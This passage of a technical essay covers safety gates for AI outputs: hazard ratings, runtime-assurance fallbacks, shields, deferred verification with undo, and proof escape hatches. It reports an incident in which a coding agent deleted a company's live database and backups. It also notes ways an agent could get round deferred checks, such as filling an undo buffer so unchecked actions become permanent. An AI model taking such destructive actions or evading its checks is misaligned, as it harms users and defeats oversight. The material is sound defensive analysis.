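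Applied strictly, this rule would put too many hazards in the top tier, because many aircraft failures would be catastrophic if the pilots did nothing, though pilots usually respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed a more practical version, in which manufacturers may count on a human response only if they have validated it with all the alarms and distractions the failure would cause. It also advised the FAA to re-examine every "major" hazard for which crew action was a key protection. An operator of an AI gate could likewise refuse to count human review as a protection until it has tested how often reviewers catch the problem. Human review can be weak protection, as in the Claude Code study, where testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

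### Reassessing after every change

A hazard rating, like a cached proof, is valid only while the facts behind it stay the same. An operator can record those facts and cancel the rating when one changes. For the heater controller, the facts might include the maximum heat it can add, the sensors it uses, the rooms it serves and how quickly a caretaker would respond to an alarm. If a generator raises the maximum from one degree to four, the gate should apply the strictest check until someone rates the controller again.

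A record like this would have flagged MCAS for reassessment when Boeing changed the system's speed range and limit. It wouldn't have guaranteed a better rating, because Boeing's simulator test left out the alarms. Assessors have to question the old assumptions as well as repeating the old test on the new design.

Re-rating takes skilled people's time. If 5% of edits cancel a rating and each new rating takes half an hour, re-rating adds an average of 1.5 minutes per edit, which is most of the 1.8 minutes the user will tolerate. Someone also has to choose which facts to record. If the list is too short, it will miss changes like the one to MCAS, and if it is too long, people will approve new ratings without thinking.

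### Using the higher tier when in doubt

When the correct tier is uncertain, the operator can default to the higher one. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models with "High" capability in certain dangerous fields. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model a month later.

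These ratings are more believable than most self-assessments because they went against the company's immediate commercial interest. But OpenAI still made the decision, and its precautionary policy is weaker than a rule because the company can drop it. Stricter safeguards can also block harmless requests, so part of the burden falls on users with legitimate questions about biology.

In the example of 1,000 actions, suppose that 10 of the 90 in the middle tier are doubtful. Moving them to the top tier adds 5,900 seconds in total and nearly doubles the average check, from 7 seconds to about 13. That is still a small fraction of the 600 seconds a top-tier check takes.

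The extra wait is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an action is dangerous in a way that only the stricter check would catch, and *H* the resulting loss, measured in time. The higher tier is the better choice if

*p·H* > 590 seconds.

If *p* is 1%, *H* has to be more than about 16 hours. Losing a production database could easily waste that much time, but a badly formatted report wouldn't. An action that is easy to undo has a smaller *H*, which can justify a lighter check.

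### Auditing the low ratings

People tend to scrutinise high ratings because they cause delay, and give low ratings little attention. An auditor should therefore concentrate on the low ones. Suppose ten of the 990 actions outside the high tier belong in it, and the auditor gives the ten-minute check to a random sample of 50. The sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the ten, and checking it takes more than eight hours, over four times as long as all the original checks together.

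A targeted audit takes much less time. If the auditor has good reason to think that the ten misrated actions are among the 90 in the middle tier, auditing a random sample of five from that tier takes 50 minutes and has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Other good targets are actions that have changed since someone last rated them, those just below a boundary, and those whose rating depends on a person stepping in.

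Audits also raise *d* for anyone who might deliberately underrate an action, if the auditor is independent and has enough time. The FAA office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. Some were new engineers, and the staff had to do certification work as well as oversight.

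## Replacing an unsafe action instead of blocking it

Even if a gate is fast and its hazard ratings are right, the user loses the value of every output it correctly rejects (*u·L* in the earlier cost model). An operator can reduce this loss by having the gate run a safe fallback action in place of the one it rejects. Control engineers call this runtime assurance and developed it for machines such as aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air to wait for a better proposal.

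If the fallback preserves seven eighths of a refused output's value, *L* falls from 240 minutes to 30. With the fast, precise gate from the earlier table, the expected loss from complying then falls from 6.0 minutes to 1.8, while bypassing the gate still takes 6.8. A user who knows that an output is in violation would still lose 31 minutes by complying, and so still has reason to bypass the gate. The fallback would have to preserve about 98% of the value to make complying the better choice for that user.

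### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a switch that hands control to the simple one before recovery becomes impossible.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is simple and slow, but not a complicated program that is much faster. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong or the program misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the user gets a correctly sorted list either way.

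Physical controllers are harder to check, because engineers often can't tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's switch tests whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. In the earlier heater example, *x* is the room's temperature, *r* the warming still to come from the radiator, and 25 degrees the cap. The fallback is to add no more heat, which lets the room settle at *x* + *r*. So the AI controller may add *a* degrees' worth of heat if

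*x* + *r* + *a* ≤ 25,

and otherwise the switch turns the heating off. At 22 degrees with 2 stored, the AI can add one degree but not two.

The AI controller can be a neural network, and its developer can replace it every week, because the proof doesn't depend on how the controller works. Engineers must still prove that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over, and that the switch acts in time. Sha adds that the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the architecture or the simple controller. An AI agent with permission to edit the switch's settings would break that condition.

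Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised, and its secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

### Needless takeovers

The switch makes a false rejection when it replaces an action that would have been safe. Suppose the radiator can store enough heat to warm the room by up to 10 degrees, but the heater has no sensor for stored heat. A sound switch then has to treat the radiator as full and turn the heating off whenever the room is above 15 degrees. If the room is at 16 and the radiator is cold, adding one degree would be harmless, but the switch turns the heating off anyway, and the people in the room would soon want to disconnect it.

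*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to set the boundary. Engineers can calculate a safe region in advance, which makes each check quick, but for complex systems that region may leave out many safe states. Alternatively, the switch can simulate the fallback before each action and intervene only if the simulated recovery fails. This takes more computing power during operation, and the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds the same trade-off in current designs. Fixed boundaries suit small devices but reduce performance, while boundaries calculated during operation are less cautious but require more computation.

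The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it returns control as soon as the system is safe, the AI may bring the system straight back to the boundary, and control can flip rapidly between the AI and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues note that this "chatter" can wear out machinery and make a ride unpleasant. A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, which reduces the flipping but makes each takeover longer.

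### Shields for learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns partly by trying bad actions, and some of these can be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that prevents the dangerous ones. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

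The shield is constructed by treating safety as a game between the system and its environment, which can do anything the world model allows. A state is winning if the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to a winning state.

One of their examples is a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, up to 6 litres can enter before it can close, which brings the tank to 99. Opening it at 94 could bring the tank to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. It intervenes several seconds before the tank could overflow.

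Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the world model. A pessimistic model can still cause needless replacements. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres is safe, but the shield will forbid it.

In a driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned sooner how best to run a water tank, and adding a shield didn't change an agent's score in the video game Seaquest. These were small simulated tasks in which safety and success mostly went together. An agent would lose more reward from shielding if the most rewarding route were also the most dangerous.

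Shields have since become easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the world model automatically for simple grid environments and computes the shield once, before training. In one environment, the floor beside a lava pit is slippery, so even a careful agent may slide in. The tool calculates the lowest achievable probability of ending up in the lava, and the user sets a threshold for the shield. A looser threshold gives the agent more freedom but a weaker safety guarantee.

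Removing a shield after training can be risky. A post-posed shield can let the agent collect the reward for the safe replacement, so the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues say such a shield has to stay in place when the agent is deployed.

### Choosing the closest safe action

A Simplex fallback can be very different from what the AI proposed. The heater switch, for example, turns the heating off even if the AI requested only slightly too much heat. A control barrier function filter instead changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep the system safe. This filter uses a barrier function to limit each action as it happens, while the earlier example used one to certify a finished controller.

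Let *h* measure the remaining safety margin, with zero at the boundary. The filter chooses the action *u* that solves

minimise |*u* − *u*_proposed|² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α·*h*.

The condition limits how quickly the system can use up its margin, and α sets how strict the limit is.

Suppose a vehicle is 4 metres from a wall. Here *h* is the distance to the wall and *u* is the speed towards it, so d*h*/d*t* = −*u*. If α is 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

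−*u* ≥ −0.5 × 4, or *u* ≤ 2 metres per second.

The filter reduces a speed of 3 metres per second proposed by the controller to 2, and leaves a proposed speed of 1 unchanged. The limit falls to 1 metre per second at 2 metres from the wall and keeps falling as the vehicle gets closer, so the vehicle slows gradually and never hits the wall. A Simplex switch with full braking as its fallback would interrupt the journey much more.

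The filter interferes less when α is larger. With α at 1, the vehicle could travel at 4 metres per second when it is 4 metres from the wall. This is safe if the vehicle can change speed instantly, as the calculation assumes, but real vehicles need room to brake. Suppose this one can slow by at most 1 metre per second every second. At 10 metres from the wall, the filter with α = 0.5 allows 5 metres per second, but stopping from that speed takes 12.5 metres, so a crash would be inevitable.

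Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by including speed in the safety margin. With the same braking limit, the vehicle is safe if the square of its speed is at most twice its distance from the wall. Its maximum safe speed is therefore about 4.5 metres per second at 10 metres and 2.8 at 4 metres.

They also say that these filters avoid chattering by adjusting actions smoothly but usually need more computing power than a switch. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering as a weakness of safety filters, so an operator should test for it.

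### How the US Air Force reduced nuisance activations

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system continually predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. It takes control only when waiting longer would leave too little room to recover.

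Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Turning it off takes little effort, so *b* in the cost model is tiny and the false rejection rate *q* has to be close to zero.

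To measure nuisance, the engineers needed to know when an alert pilot would act. They defined the time available as how much longer the system could wait before its recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery at the limit of their comfort. From the results, the engineers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time than that counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The system therefore has only 1.5 seconds to act without being a nuisance or too late.

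Skoog's test plan included separate blocks of flights to test for nuisance potential. In the collision tests over smooth terrain, crews started with at least four seconds available and worked down to 1.5 seconds. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries over 141 flight hours. It also reports low-level flights to check for unwarranted activations.

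Engineers reduced nuisance activations partly by making the recovery more aggressive. An F-16 that pulls up at 5 g needs less room, so the system can wait longer before acting. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* also describes changes after 2010 to the predicted paths, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot controls. These changes increased protection and reduced nuisance activations.

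Other design choices gave up some protection. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off. It also won't activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. A conservative gate for software blocks any output it can't check, but here blocking the pilot's commands means taking control of the aircraft. If the system does that with faulty data, it can cause a crash, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

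The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system, Auto GCAS, has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is a developer's estimate, and the number of saves doesn't show how often the system activated needlessly. Still, the saves are strong evidence that pilots left the system on.

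Civilian aircraft are a harder case. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) say that pilots often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too easily. Civilian autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so they have to begin a recovery earlier. A test programme of 53 flights suggested that giving the system several escape routes could compensate for the earlier recovery, but also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) proposed control barrier functions that adapt to flight conditions to reduce nuisance activations.

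### Learned controllers and software agents

Researchers now use the same methods to contain neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using Simplex to limit what a learned controller may do when full verification isn't feasible. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to two systems and points out that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each. This design work limits how widely an operator can use the method.

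Better communication between the two controllers may reduce needless takeovers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends the complex one limited information for this purpose. Synergistic Simplex extends this cooperation to perception, the part of the system that interprets sensor data.

Software agents rarely have a fallback verified in advance. Their guardrails usually return the blocked action with an explanation and let the agent suggest another, as in *OSGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) has the agent refuse if the request itself is harmful and revise the action if it can be made safe. The guardrail then checks the new action. This is a repair loop for single actions, so repeated attempts carry the same risk as in other repair loops.

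*RAIL Guard* (2026) measured how such a system affects an agent's work:

| Protection | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 70.2% |
| Check before each action | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Check and remediation | 7.1% | 71.3% |

The guardrail had no measurable effect on task completion, but about two thirds of the unsafe actions remained. Most of the improvement came from the check rather than the remediation. The completion rates are uncertain because a figure caption gives them as 34% to 38%. In a separate experiment on text, having the server repair the content reduced its utility by 22.3%.

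Guardrails can also be too strict. *StepGuard* (2026) changed its guardrail's training and narrowed the gap between its accuracy on safe and unsafe actions from 13 points to 8. The agents' utility rose by up to 6.7 points, while the attack success rate rose by 0.3 points. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but the guardrail is weaker by the earlier test because it lets more attacks through.

### When there is no safe substitute

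Runtime assurance works best when engineers know a safe fallback action, such as stopping a car or keeping an aircraft circling. Many AI outputs have no such fallback. For example, if a patient asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together, a wrong "yes" could injure them, but so could a refusal if they then stop taking a medicine they need. Telling the patient to ask a pharmacist is often sensible, but nobody can prove that it is safe for every patient who might ask.

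A takeover can't undo an irreversible action, such as emailing a password to a stranger. The gate has to check the message before the agent sends it, and if it finds a violation, the best it can usually do is block the message. Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If the heater's specification also requires the room to stay above 5 degrees so that the pipes don't freeze, turning the heating off can violate it.

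Even a verified fallback can fail if the world model is wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a system behaves, so the original Simplex design no longer works. In the vehicle example, a wet floor that halved the available braking would reduce the safe speed at 4 metres from 2.8 metres per second to 2. A filter that still used the old figure could approve a speed too high for the vehicle to stop in time. Shields have the same weakness, because their proof covers only environments that fit the model.

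Frequent takeovers can prevent the AI from finishing its task. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a replacement that ruins the plan, 64% of attempts will fail. An agent can also get stuck in a loop where the fallback returns it to a safe state and it proposes the same forbidden action again. The safety specification holds throughout, so a log of violations would be empty. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the fallback is in control, which would help an operator find these loops.

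## Acting first and verifying later

A fallback reduces what users lose when a gate refuses an action, but they still wait for the verdict. Deferred verification removes most of that wait. The system lets an action go ahead in a contained or reversible way, checks it in the background, and commits or undoes it. For example, an AI agent could edit a private copy of the heater's settings file and move on to its next task while the verifier checks the edit. If the edit passes, the system replaces the live file with the copy; otherwise, it deletes the copy.

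Containment gives a stronger guarantee than reversibility. While an action is contained, nothing outside can see it or depend on it, so a sound check still stops every violation before it takes effect. A reversible action takes effect immediately, and the system relies on being able to undo it, so the operator can promise only that a violation won't last long. If a new controller heats a room to 26 degrees before the verifier rejects it, turning off the heating doesn't undo the violation of the room's 25-degree cap.

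### Optimistic databases

The idea comes from databases, where two programs that change the same record at once can corrupt it. The usual protection was a lock, which makes one program wait until the other finishes. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) pointed out that most of this waiting may be unnecessary. If two programs each pick one of *n* records at random, they need a lock only about once in *n* transactions.

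In optimistic concurrency control, each database transaction makes its changes on private copies of the data. When the transaction finishes, the database checks whether another transaction has meanwhile changed anything the first one read. If not, the copies replace the originals. Otherwise, the database discards the copies and the transaction starts again.

Two of their rules are useful for any gate that defers its checks. First, they treated returning an answer to a user as a change that needs validation beforehand, because an answer can do damage too. Second, because a database can't keep records of past changes forever, a transaction fails validation and starts again if it runs so long that the database no longer has the records needed to check it.

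Optimistic validation needs spare computing power, because the computer has to repeat any work that fails validation. Rahm and Thomasian (1990) cited simulations in which this method performed about as well as locking, except when processors were already busy.

### When deferral costs less

Suppose checking an action in advance costs the user 5 minutes. If 1% of actions are bad and undoing one takes 120 minutes, deferral costs an average of

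0.01 × 120 = 1.2 minutes.

Now suppose that one bad action in 100 is irreversible and does harm worth 100,000 minutes. The average becomes

0.01 × (0.99 × 120 + 0.01 × 100,000) = 11.2 minutes,

so checking in advance is cheaper. The two methods break even when about one bad action in 260 is irreversible, which is one in 26,000 of all actions. An operator could go months without seeing such an action and wrongly conclude that deferral was the cheaper choice.

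It is usually better for the operator to check actions that could be irreversible before they run and to check the rest afterward. If 10% of actions could be irreversible, only those have to wait for a check.

| Illustrative policy | Average cost per action |
|---|---|
| Check everything in advance | 5.0 minutes |
| Defer everything, if every bad action is reversible | 1.2 minutes |
| Defer everything, if one bad action in 100 is irreversible | 11.2 minutes |
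| Check the riskiest 10% in advance and defer the rest | 1.6 minutes |

The last figure holds only if the 10% includes every irreversible action. As with hazard ratings, people who want to avoid the wait have a reason to label an action reversible when it isn't.

Deferral also makes false rejections worse, because the system undoes good work that other people may already be using. If the checker falsely rejects 2% of actions and each takes 120 minutes to undo, that adds 2.4 minutes per action on average. In the fast, precise gate from the earlier cost model, the same false rejection rate added only 0.2 minutes.

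### Blockchain rollups and the verifier's dilemma

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers check independently, which makes each transaction expensive. A rollup saves money by processing transactions elsewhere and posting only the results to the blockchain. The two common designs are optimistic rollups and validity rollups. An optimistic rollup accepts each result provisionally and gives validators a challenge period to prove fraud. A validity rollup requires a cryptographic proof with each batch of transactions, so it resembles the proof-carrying code described earlier.

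| | Optimistic rollup | Validity rollup |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a final result | The challenge period, commonly about a week | The time needed to generate and check a proof, usually much shorter |
| Cost when everyone is honest | Validators re-run the transactions | The operator has to generate a proof for every batch |
| Who has to check | At least one honest validator, who must stay alert | The main chain, automatically |

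The optimistic design is cheaper to run when fraud is rare, but it can be slower for someone who needs a final result. For example, users of optimistic rollups can't withdraw their deposits until the challenge period ends (Landis, 2023, *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*).

Rare fraud also creates what researchers call the verifier's dilemma. Validators earn nothing by checking honest results, so if fraud never happens, they have no financial reason to keep checking, and once they all stop, fraud becomes profitable.

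Larger rewards may not solve this. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) found that raising the reward for catching a false result can make checking less likely, because it also deters the fraud that makes checking worthwhile. A simple version of the argument has one proposer and one checker. Checking costs *C*, a caught proposer forfeits *R* to the checker, and the checker loses *L* if a fraud gets through. The checker is indifferent between checking and staying idle when the probability of fraud is

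*C* / (*R* + *L*).

If a successful fraud gains the proposer *U*, the proposer is indifferent between cheating and honesty when the probability that nobody checks is

*R* / (*U* + *R*).

Suppose *C* is 1, *R* and *L* are both 50, and *U* is 950. The proposer then cheats 1% of the time and the checker stays idle 5% of the time, so fraud succeeds in 0.05% of cases. Doubling *R* to 100 cuts attempted fraud to 0.67%, but the checker now stays idle 9.5% of the time and successful fraud rises to 0.063%. Real proposers and checkers may not calculate this carefully, but an operator still can't assume that a large reward will keep checkers alert.

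*Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes testing validators at random and fining those who fail to respond correctly or on time. Another option is to appoint dedicated checkers, but *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) warns that they would be a central point of failure that an attacker could bribe.

An organisation that checks its own AI system doesn't have to pay outsiders to do it, but it may still cut spending on a checker that hasn't found a violation in a year. It can guard against this by adding known, contained violations to the queue and measuring how many the checker catches and how quickly.

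### Testing code before or after merging

Companies whose engineers share one large codebase face a similar choice. They can test each change before merging it, or merge first and test later. Testing later lets engineers move on sooner, but a bad change can break everyone else's work until someone removes it.

Uber tests code changes before merging them and uses speculation to shorten the wait. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's SubmitQueue system, which handles tens of thousands of changes a month from more than 4,000 engineers. If change B conflicts with an earlier change A that is still waiting, whether B should be tested with A or without it depends on whether A passes. SubmitQueue can build and test B both ways, so the relevant result may be ready when A's outcome is known. If B passes both with and without A, or fails both times, SubmitQueue can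 decide on B without waiting for A.

Three changes that all conflict with one another can need up to 7 builds, and ten can need up to 1,023, so SubmitQueue predicts which builds it is most likely to need. An earlier version changed its selection of builds so often that it aborted an estimated 40% to 65% of them before they finished. After Uber improved the predictions and stopped running unlikely builds, use of its testing infrastructure fell by about 53% and the 95th-percentile waiting time fell by 37%. These are Uber's own before-and-after figures, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

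A gate could run speculative proofs in the same way. SubmitQueue completes every check before merging a change, so speculation can waste computation but can't let a failing change through. The system is complicated, though, and *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) notes that a company adopting Uber's approach may have to overhaul its whole testing infrastructure.

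### Undo and containment for AI agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for checking an AI agent's actions after they run. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. Their system runs the agent's action, then lets the user keep or undo the result. When an action can't be undone, the system limits the possible damage by restricting which accounts the agent can use.

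GoEX offers two kinds of undo for databases. It can hold a transaction open until the user approves it, which relies on the database's own guarantees but slows other users. It can also have a language model write a command that reverses the action, and test that command on a small artificial database. The second method scales better, but the model may write a faulty reversal that passes the test.

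Later systems prepare to undo an action before running it. In *CoAgent* (2026), every reversible tool first saves whatever it would need to reverse its action. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first copies the contents. Tools that send email or make payments can't be reversed, so CoAgent blocks them until all earlier agents have committed their work.

In an example from *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), an agent books a holiday. Atomix makes the hotel and flight reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email until the whole booking is ready. In tests, it stopped all 500 invalid emails and released all 500 valid ones. This protection depends on someone correctly labelling email as irreversible. The hotel and airline can also see the reservations before Atomix commits them, and may charge a cancellation fee.

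The researchers also made 30% of tool calls fail at random. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while most of the alternatives completed at most two. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work did almost as well, with 16, but this method can't undo an email that has already been sent.

Holding effects back also lets a gate check several actions together. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a team's chat channel. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the password. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps file changes in a private copy and outgoing messages in a queue until it has checked the whole task. In the paper's tests, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harmful effect, compared with 14 for methods based on existing defences. The comparison focuses on harm that develops over several steps,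 so it doesn't show how often Cordon would help in ordinary use.

Deferring verification can also speed up agents. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts an agent's next actions and runs them early in isolated copies. It uses a result only if the agent then requests the same action and the files it read haven't changed. Actions it can't contain run only when the agent requests them. The system made coding agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast. An audit of 4,010 validation decisions found no false acceptances, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.07%.

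### Why undo often fails

Acting before verifying is riskier if an agent can't recover from errors. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business tasks in which a service carried out a request but its confirmation got lost. An agent that retries the request may charge a customer twice. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but when the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise solve. Agents that just retried caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials.

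A standard remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the service can detect repeats. On the three services that supported such keys, agents always recovered and caused no duplicates. Six of the other nine services had no protection against duplicates, so the keys made no difference. The main experiment used two small open models, but Sah and colleagues report a similar gap between normal performance and recovery in commercial models.

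An undo command can also do damage even when it succeeds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: the system has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has permission to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. In tests where a colleague edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit if the agent and colleague had changed different paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

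Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a draft register of 536 tools that agents use and labelled 115 of them irreversible. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 of 148 ratings and thought recovery would be harder than the register indicated in 67 of the others. The review wasn't independent, so it doesn't show which ratings were right, but it suggests that operators should test whether they can undo a tool's actions in their own setting before trusting its label.

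A case from April 2026 shows what can happen without such a test. A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, tried to fix a login problem by deleting what it assumed was a test volume. Jacobs' *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that this erased the live database in nine seconds, along with the recent backups stored on the same volume. The company started rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. PocketOS recovered the data two days later, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*, but its customers had already spent days doing emergency work by hand.

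Few researchers have measured how well agents can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 with any way to roll back changes.

### Conditions for keeping the guarantee

A gate that checks actions after they run gives the same guarantee as one that checks them first, but only if the actions have no outside effect until they pass. Effects on other agents count as outside effects. If one agent reads another's unverified settings file and acts on it, deleting the file later won't undo what the second agent did. The system can either hide unverified work from other agents or track which agents used it and hold back their results too.

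If the operator accepts reversible actions as well, the check must finish while undo is still possible. If the system keeps a deleted file for 24 hours, a verdict after 25 hours comes too late to restore it. A shorter limit is often better, because people build on an action before its check finishes. In the earlier calculation, deferring the check stops being worthwhile once the average undo takes more than 500 minutes.

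The check also has to run for every action, even after a long period without violations. The agent must not be able to switch it off, mark its own work as checked or delete the saved state.

Finally, the operator has to test whether undo works. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested recovery procedure that covers settings, stored data and software versions. A realistic test would include changes that other people made after the agent's action, since undo can erase those changes without reporting an error.

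### How a backlog turns deferral into omission

Deferring checks works well for short peaks in volume. Suppose a checker can process 900 actions a day and each action can be undone for 24 hours. If 1,500 actions arrive one day and 600 on each of the next two, the checker clears the backlog by the end of the third day, and no action waits more than about 16 hours, which is within the undo period.

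A permanent shortfall is much worse. If 1,000 actions arrive every day, the backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 900 after nine days. If the checker takes actions in order, every action submitted after that gets its verdict too late to undo, even though the checker still processes 900 actions a day and its log looks normal. Skipping actions that can no longer be undone would let the checker review 900 a day in time, but the other 100 would become permanent without a check. If 1% of actions are bad, an average of one bad action a day would get through.

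*enclawed* (2026) describes a security framework for AI assistants that keeps undo records in a memory buffer of limited size. When the buffer is full, the framework is designed to discard records to make room and treat the corresponding actions as "implicitly committed". That may be reasonable for a convenience feature, but in a gate, an agent could make its unchecked actions permanent by acting often enough to fill the buffer.

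Kung and Robinson's rule is safer, because a transaction that the database can no longer check has to start again. A gate could likewise undo any action that has no verdict by the deadline. In the example, it would undo 100 actions a day, about 99 of them good. The operator could instead stop accepting new actions when the backlog gets too long, which avoids undoing good actions but makes users wait again.

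## Recorded exceptions in strict checkers

Deferring a check doesn't help if the gate can never reach a verdict. For some correct outputs, nobody can find a proof in time, and others depend on facts that no verifier can establish from the code, such as how many readings a sensor delivers. A gate that allows no exceptions rejects all of these outputs. The user can then ship them only by turning the gate off, often for a whole file or project.

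An escape hatch lets a named claim go unproved, with permission and on the record. Suppose a verifier can prove 199 of a program's 200 proof obligations. If the user turns off the check for the whole program, the operator loses all 199 proofs. With an escape hatch, the operator keeps them, and a reviewer has only one claim to read.

The program is then guaranteed to meet its specification only if the unproved claim is true. By the earlier test, accepting the program weakens the gate unless someone establishes the claim another way, for example by measuring the sensor.

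### Escape hatches in four languages

In Lean, `sorry` takes the place of a missing proof. The first theorem below is about the earlier function that splits eight readings into two groups. It states that the last position is always less than 8.

```lean
theorem last_position (n : Nat) (h : n ≤ 8) :
    n + (8 - n) - 1 < 8 := sorry

theorem split_at_three : 3 + (8 - 3) - 1 < 8 :=
  last_position 3 (by decide)

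#print axioms split_at_three   -- lists sorryAx
```

Lean still checks that the second theorem follows from the first, but it assumes the first using `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything, according to Lean's *Axioms*. The last line of the code lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. An auditor needs this list because the editor gives a theorem its tick marks even if another theorem it relies on contains `sorry`, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. The Fermat project's axiom check guarded against the same problem.

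Dafny's equivalent is `assume`:

```dafny
method ReadAt(a: array<int>, i: int) returns (r: int)
  requires a.Length == 8
{
  assume {:axiom} 0 <= i < 8;  // callers check the range
  r := a[i];
}
```

The verifier still checks the array read, but it assumes that *i* is in range. A plain `assume` produces a warning to remind the author to replace it with a proof. According to Dafny's reference manual, adding `{:axiom}` removes the warning and means that the author takes responsibility for the claim. An auditor can search for the keyword or run Dafny's audit command. The author could instead write `expect`, which makes the same assumption but tests it whenever the program runs. If a caller passes 8, the program stops before the read.

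SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, lets an author justify a particular message:

```ada
Average := Total / Count;
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive,
   "divide by zero", "Count is at least 1, see review 42");
```

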